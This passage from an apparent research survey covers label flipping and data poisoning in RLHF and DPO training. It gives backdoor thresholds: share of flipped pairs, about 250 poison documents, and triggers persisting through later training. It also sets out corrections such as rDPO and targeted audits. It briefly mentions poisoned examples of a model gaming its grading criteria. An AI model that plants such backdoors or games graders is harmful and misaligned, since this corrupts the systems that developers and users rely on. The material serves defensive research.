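The table puts the main thresholds together. The figures for policies all come from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Damage to | Pairs flipped or altered | Training | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a reward model | 0.5%, random | Reward model only | Accuracy falls from 73% to 43% |
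| Safety of a policy | 5%, random | RLHF, 1 epoch of PPO | Harmful answers begin to appear |
| Safety of a policy | 0.5%, chosen | DPO, 5 epochs | Harmfulness rating of 3.4 out of 5 |
| Safety of a policy | 5%, chosen | DPO, 2 epochs | Harmfulness rating of 4.0 out of 5 |
| Helpfulness of a policy | 5%, chosen | DPO, 1 epoch | Score falls from 56 to 17 |
| Helpfulness of a policy | 3% | DPO | Score falls from 63 to 27 |

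The 3% figure comes from a test on Llama-3-8B in which the trigger was a date. The damage persisted with later dates that hadn't appeared in training, so the model had learned something more general than a fixed string.

The evidence so far doesn't show that damaging safety takes fewer triggered flips than damaging helpfulness, and the one side-by-side test leans slightly the other way. The reported thresholds are 0.5% for safety and 5% for helpfulness, but the safety figure comes from five epochs of training and the helpfulness figure from one. Fu and colleagues didn't test attacks on helpfulness at 0.5% or 1%, so the gap may simply reflect the rates that researchers tried. At 5% chosen flips with DPO, Llama 2 7B lost most of its safety in one experiment and most of its helpfulness in the other.

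### Share or number?

If 212 triggered flips are enough in a dataset of 42,537 pairs, a dataset ten times as large might need 2,120, or it might still need only 212. These preference experiments can't show which is true, because they raise the share of flips within a dataset of fixed size, which also raises the number.

Rando and Tramèr considered the share of flipped pairs more important than the number of triggered prompts seen in training. When they trained the policy for two epochs with 3% of the pairs flipped, the attack succeeded but was weaker than after one epoch with 5%, even though two epochs at 3% include as many triggered prompts as one epoch at 6%. However, the second epoch repeated the same prompts. The 5% dataset had a larger share of flipped pairs and also more distinct ones, so either could explain the stronger attack.

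Theory also gives some support to the idea that the share of wrong pairs matters. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a result by Nika and colleagues (2025) that an attacker who adds wrong pairs to a dataset needs a number proportional to the dataset's size. That makes sense when the wrong pairs have to outweigh correct ones. When the wrong pairs share a trigger, there are no correct labels to outweigh, so the attacker might need far fewer.

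The evidence on how many examples are enough comes from training text, which a model learns to reproduce, rather than from preference labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included up to 500 documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

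Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished chat models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. In a similar test, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch from English to German after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size. Based on a curve fitted to those runs, a hundredfold increase in data would raise the number needed for an 80% success rate by only about a sixth.

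The harmful-request test doesn't show what happens when the number of correct safety examples grows, and this limitation matters for preference data. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The extra clean data was harmless instructions, so the test shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the attack.

The order of training also mattered. When the poisoned examples all came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards almost eliminated their effect. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples that directly contradicted the unwanted behaviour were enough to cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. But later training doesn't always remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), with 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 22.5% of prompts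 after supervised fine-tuning, 24.2% after DPO and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. With 0.01% or less poisoned, the figure was at most 1.4% at the end of training. These results come from a single run at each poisoning rate.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a triggered effect stronger. They also studied training text rather than preference labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but all the prompts included a trigger. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists from the ordinary model to the training data, with no trigger in the prompts, the model answered 72% of triggered prompts in German and none of the others.

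Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the German tendency belongs to the trigger or to the number task. Clean examples of the same task rule out the second possibility. In a simple regression model, the share of the tendency that appears on triggered prompts is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the starting model's resistance to linking the tendency with the task and with the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and closely matching clean data, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L\approx0.03$ on their own and $0.76$ with 100,000 clean examples. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ stays at about $0.06$ however much clean data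 is available. In the experiment itself, Qwen3-8B needed about 500.

Clarke and colleagues found a smaller effect with harmful behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria, with an instruction in the prompt as the trigger. When all the training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to triggered prompts were misaligned, compared with 15.7% when only a fifth of the examples were poisoned.

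A dataset with triggered flips already contains the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, because most of its pairs have similar prompts, correct labels and no trigger. If preference training followed their formula, more clean pairs would barely weaken the attack, and the number of flipped pairs would matter much more than their share. But it might not follow the formula, because a label only ranks two existing answers, while a training text supplies the behaviour to imitate. In RLHF, the developer may also train the policy on a fixed number of sampled prompts. Adding clean pairs would then leave fewer triggered prompts in the sample, so the share would matter again.

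## How often real labels are wrong, and whether one correction suits both kinds

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers flipped the labels themselves, so they knew how many were wrong. A developer with a real dataset doesn't know how many of its labels are wrong. If harm labels are wrong more often than helpfulness labels, safety could suffer more even when each flip does the same damage, and a correction that assumes a single flip rate would repair one kind of label better than the other.

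### What the estimates count

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates error rates for five datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model trained on other examples confidently predicts a different one:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
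| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit replies) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The rows measure different things, so the lowest rate, in the safety dataset, may not mean that harm labels are more reliable. In this paper's experiments, a PKU-SafeRLHF label records how severe the harm in a single answer is, while an HH-RLHF label records which of two answers won. The 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF are exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so each pair's winner and loser were probably judged separately in the check.

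A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. Suppose every label is right and the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution of quality. Even the best possible judge that sees one answer at a time would call every above-average answer a winner, and so would disagree with a quarter of the labels. So the 39% figure is a poor estimate of how many HH-RLHF pairs are flipped.

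Agreement between people gives another rough estimate. Wu had 50 people compare answers from HH-RLHF, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The original researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. If every pair has one right answer and both sides err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2+e^2,$$

which gives an error rate of about 33% for the lower figure and 25% for the higher one. Many of these pairs are close calls, though, where "wrong" may mean little. Neither figure separates harm pairs from helpfulness pairs.

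The largest documented error affected helpfulness labels. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after release, until somebody inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

### Annotators rarely notice a swapped choice

Wu's 50 participants also took part in a test of whether people notice when their choice is reversed. They picked the better of two AI answers, then justified their choice on a page that showed the chosen answer. In four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

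Wu swapped the answers after participants had made their choices, so the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed doesn't measure how often labels are wrong. But it suggests that developers can't find reversed labels by asking annotators to review their recorded choices. Showing both answers might work better, since Wu's participants saw only one. A swap between a refusal and a set of instructions should also be easier to notice than one between two accounts of Lucifer, but Wu doesn't report results for harm pairs separately.

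AI judges did better under some conditions. Wu told fifteen chat models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time while their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a choice, with no reasoning, four models became significantly easier to mislead, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models resisted almost every time in both conditions.

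### Do errors about harm lean one way?

Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that all favour the less safe answer don't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report this kind of bias in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They split the raters at the median by how consistent their ratings were. The less consistent half was more permissive, giving harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average.

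Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 PluriHarms prompts and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from consistent ones changed the verdict on 17 prompts (about 11%), and drawing only from inconsistent ones changed it on 11. The 18.6% looks like the two counts added together.

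The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly grouped prompts. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme would score as less consistent than one who gives everything in the theme 100, whose score would be perfect. Strict raters may therefore look more reliable partly because their ratings are already at or near the top of the scale.

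A test with reworded prompts is more convincing. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Ordinary ratings can be just as unstable. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings for chat answers, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

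Ghafouri and colleagues also counted how often each person gave similar items ratings at least 15 points apart. The median rate per person was higher in PRISM (56.4%) than in PluriHarms (36.7%), but the pooled rate was lower (19.9% against 35.7%), so these figures don't show which kind of judgement is less reliable. They also concern ratings of single prompts or answers, and someone who rates inconsistently may still correctly pick the safer of two answers.

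Clinicians provide a closer comparison. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed votes from doctors and other clinicians who picked the better of two AI answers to a medical question. The same clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The table shows how the preferred answer's score compared with the other's in about 5,160 votes:

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored lower | Scores tied | Preferred answer scored higher |
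|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |

Excluding ties, 6.9% of votes contradicted the harmlessness scores, about twice the 3.3% that contradicted the accuracy scores. Many of the harmlessness contradictions may not be mistakes, because the clinicians voted for the better answer overall, and a slightly less safe answer can still be better overall if it is more accurate or complete. The same people gave the scores and the votes, so the two probably agree more often than independent judgements would.

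Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 46.0% of the votes carried no positive signal about harmlessness. That figure is the sum of the first two columns, and more than nine-tenths of it consists of ties. When a clinician considers two answers equally safe, the vote can't be a flipped safety label because it contains no information about safety.

### Two things that look like flips

In many harm pairs, both answers are unsafe. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, counted such pairs in an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF and cited figures for the data used to align Meta's Llama 2:

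| Dataset | One safe answer, one unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 37.2% | 15.7% | 47.1% |
| Llama 2 alignment data | 18% | 47% | 35% |

The share of preferred answers that are unsafe overstates the flip rate, because some of those answers were paired with worse ones. Those labels are correct, and reversing them would make the data worse. But these pairs can't teach the model to refuse, because neither answer is a refusal.

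The distinction also matters for estimating the damage from flipped labels. If 10% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels were flipped at random, only about 3.7% of the pairs would have an unsafe answer labeled as better than a safe one. Most of the other flips would be in pairs where both answers are unsafe or both are safe.

A label can also be correct about helpfulness but look wrong if read as a judgment of safety. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examines this in a version of UltraFeedback that reduces several scores to one preferred answer per prompt. On 500 random pairs, two general-purpose reward models matched 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels, while a scorer trained on separate safety data matched only 45.2%.

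The labels seem largely unrelated to safety rather than opposed to it, even though more than half would look flipped if read as safety labels. The 45.2% agreement is only 24 pairs short of an even split, and random UltraFeedback prompts contain little for a safety scorer to judge. Reversing every label that didn't match the scorer's ranking would damage the helpfulness data to follow a very weak safety signal.

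The conflict is much sharper in votes from LMArena, the public website behind the LMSYS data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers and checked which features predicted the votes. On LMArena, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points after they controlled for length. They read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that voters overwhelmingly chose an unsafe answer over a proper refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

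The LMArena voters probably chose the responses they meant to choose. They wanted an answer and voted for the response that gave it, so their votes accurately record what they found useful. As safety labels, however, most of these votes are wrong in the same direction, favoring the unsafe answer. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on them scored 8.9% on the safety section of *RewardBench 2*, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It had learned to score unsafe answers higher, as the margin formula predicts when more than half the labels on one kind of pair are wrong.

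Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other sections stayed within its original margin of error. This is strong evidence that a small group of labels that lean the same way can ruin safety without an attacker. It doesn't show that harm labels are wrong more often in general, since the labels in HH-RLHF lean the opposite way.

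### One flip rate for both kinds of pair

Most simple corrections for flips need an estimate of how common they are. Chowdhury and colleagues build theirs, rDPO, from two copies of the DPO loss. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss for a pair with its label as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. If the developer assumes that a share $a$ of the labels is flipped, the corrected loss is

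$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_a=\frac{(1-a)\,\mathcal{L}-a\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2a}.$$

When $a$ equals the true flip rate, the subtraction removes the average effect of the flips, so the corrected loss on flipped data has the same average as the ordinary loss on clean data. The same correction works for a reward model's loss.

Now suppose the developer assumes $a$ but the true rate for some kind of pair is $e$. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}$ for the loss with the correct label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$ for the loss with the flipped one. A share $1-e$ of the pairs has the correct label and contributes $(1-a)\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}-a\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$. The remaining share $e$ contributes $(1-a)\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}-a\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}$. Adding these up and dividing by $1-2a$ gives

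$$\frac{1-e-a}{1-2a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}+\frac{e-a}{1-2a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The two weights add up to 1, so this is the average loss of an uncorrected dataset with a flip rate of

$$\frac{e-a}{1-2a}.$$

Take 100,000 pairs, of which 5% are harm pairs with 20% of their labels flipped and 95% are helpfulness pairs with 5% flipped. The average flip rate is $0.05\times0.20+0.95\times0.05=5.75\%$. Correcting everything at that rate leaves the harm pairs with

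$$\frac{0.20-0.0575}{1-0.115}\approx16.1\%.$$

The correction removes practically all the effect of the flips on helpfulness pairs but less than a fifth of it on harm pairs. For clear harm pairs, the ideal margin rises only from 1.39 to 1.65. Other assumed rates divide the error differently:

| Assumed flip rate | Left over on harm pairs | Left over on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 20% | 5% |
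| 5.75% | 16.1% | −0.8% |
| 10% | 12.5% | −6.3% |
| 20% | 0% | −25% |

A negative rate means the correction overshoots. At −25%, training treats a helpfulness judgement that would split annotators 60–40 as if it would split them 65–35. It treats a 90–10 split as more than unanimous, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. If a developer assumes a high flip rate everywhere to protect safety, the model becomes overconfident about helpfulness.

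Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If 95% of the held-out pairs concern helpfulness, the chosen rate will mostly suit helpfulness. Using a separate rate for each kind of pair solves the problem in theory, since the leftover is zero whenever $a=e$. But this requires knowing which pairs concern harm, and the same problem can recur among those pairs if, say, labels about medicines are wrong more often than labels about weapons.

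In the 2024 paper that introduced it, rDPO outperformed ordinary DPO on two tasks. With 40% of the labels flipped in a film-review task, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88. On HH-RLHF, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, rDPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for DPO. Conservative DPO, which blends the two losses instead of subtracting one, improved it by only 39.2%. These results don't separate the gain on harm from the gain on helpfulness.

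The correction also doesn't identify which labels are flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it adds the same amount, $a/(1-2a)$, to the weight of every pair. At an assumed rate of 20%, each label pushes its pair's margin with a weight of at least 0.33, however large that margin already is. On average the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, but a network that memorises individual pairs will learn the wrong ones more forcefully than it would under ordinary DPO. The correction doesn't restore lost information either. By the classical formula, 5,000 harm pairs with 20% flips still carry only as much information as 1,800 clean ones.

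### Judging pairs one at a time

Estimating a flip probability for each pair would avoid the problem of a shared rate, but the labels alone don't provide enough information to do this. Suppose 68% of the labels on one kind of pair favour the same answer. Careful annotators might favour it 68% of the time with no flips, 80% of the time with 20% flips, or 95% of the time with 30% flips. All three produce the same 68% split, so a method needs another assumption or more evidence to choose between them.

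In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO, which models the true preference and the flip as separate steps. It predicts each pair's flip probability from features related to how people annotate, and alternates between updating those predictions and training the policy. Harm pairs can therefore have a higher estimated flip rate than helpfulness pairs without anyone setting it by hand. However, the method assumes that the chosen features explain the flips. A model can easily mistake a consistent lean, like the one on LMArena, for a true preference.

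CleanRM, which produced safer policies than uncorrected training, relies instead on a small set of correct labels, which cost money to obtain. A thousand pairs drawn at random from the example dataset would include only about 50 harm pairs, so a developer concerned about safety should deliberately include more.

Other methods, such as SelectiveRM, discard suspect labels. SelectiveRM discards a share equal to Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate, and it worked best when that share was close to the true error rate. A developer who relied on the estimate for HH-RLHF would discard nearly two labels in five, and many of those would be correct if the estimate is as inflated as it appears. With a single quota for the whole dataset, one kind of pair could also lose far more labels than the other.

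Trim-K Robust-DPO, published in October 2026, drops pairs with high leverage, which is a measure of how strongly one example can pull a fitted model toward itself. In ordinary linear regression, leverage depends on how unusual an example's features are and not on its label. If a pair's only feature is whether it concerns harm or helpfulness, its leverage is one divided by the number of pairs in its group. With 5,000 harm pairs and 95,000 helpfulness pairs, each harm pair would have 19 times the leverage of each helpfulness pair, and a rule based only on leverage would discard harm pairs first, whether or not their labels were wrong. Trimming is useful against a few influential flips, but a developer should check how many harm pairs remain afterward.

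Shi and colleagues took a more targeted approach in *SAFER*. They used the same safety features that had helped them pick damaging flips to find pairs whose preferred answer looked less safe than the rejected one. Removing those pairs improved the reward model's safety accuracy without lowering its chat performance. The method needs a trained reward model, an autoencoder and a judgement about which features concern safety, so it repairs only the kind of error its users chose to look for. It can also discard correct helpfulness labels that favour the riskier answer.

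Movva and colleagues' success with LMArena raises the question of whether to remove suspect labels or reverse them. Suppose a suspect label is wrong with probability $q$. Removing it changes the lead of correct labels over wrong ones by $+1$ if it is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct, an average of $2q-1$. Reversing it changes the lead by $+2$ or $-2$, an average of $2(2q-1)$. Both help on average only if $q$ is more than one half, and reversal doubles both the possible gain and the possible loss. Reversal makes sense for a group such as the refusals on LMArena, where reading a sample shows that nearly all the labels are wrong.

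Separate ratings make such decisions easier. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's vote when the same clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. When they ranked the AI models again, several changed position. This method doesn't require guessing statistically which votes conflict with safety, but annotators have to score every answer on more than one criterion. It also automatically puts safety and accuracy ahead of everything else the clinician valued.

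### Auditing harm pairs on their own

All of these choices depend on how often harm labels are wrong, and a random audit of the whole dataset reveals little about that when harm pairs are rare. In the example dataset, 400 randomly chosen pairs would include about 20 harm pairs, four of them flipped. The table compares this with an audit of 400 harm pairs. Its last column shows the flip rate left over if the developer corrects harm labels at either end of the estimated range:

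| Pairs audited | Harm pairs | Flips found among them | 95% range for the harm flip rate | Left over after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% | 14% to −138% |
| 400 harm pairs | 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% | 6% to −8% |

Correcting at a rate based on 20 pairs could be worse than not correcting at all. A random audit would have to cover about 8,000 pairs to include as many harm pairs as the targeted audit.

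The number of pairs a developer must audit to find out whether harm labels are wrong more often than helpfulness labels depends on how far apart the error rates are. If the true rates are 20% and 5%, auditing 75 pairs of each kind gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they are 8% and 5%, the audit needs about 1,060 of each. The overall error rate is much less useful for detecting a problem with harm labels. Raising the harm flip rate from 5% to 20% raises the rate for the whole dataset only from 5% to 5.75%, and a random audit would need around 7,000 pairs to detect that increase, even if the developer knew the normal rate exactly.

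Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor is wrong on a share $c$ of the pairs, independently of the original label, the auditor and the label disagree at a rate of $d=e(1-c)+c(1-e)$. Solving for the true flip rate gives

$$e=\frac{d-c}{1-2c},$$

which has the same form as the leftover rate in rDPO. With $c=10\%$, a disagreement rate of 26% means that 20% of the labels are flipped. The developer can estimate $c$ by having two auditors judge the same pairs, but should do so separately for harm and helpfulness, since auditors may find one kind harder.

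Wu's swapped choices suggest that auditors should read both answers and choose one before seeing the recorded label. They should also record which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Otherwise they may count a correct choice between two unsafe answers, or a correct helpfulness label, as a flip. If the harm pairs resemble the early release of PKU-SafeRLHF, only about 149 of the 400 would compare a safe answer with an unsafe one. If a fifth of those were flipped, the estimated flip rate for them would range from 14% to 27%. A developer who mainly wants to protect refusals should therefore base the sample size on the number of safe-unsafe pairs.
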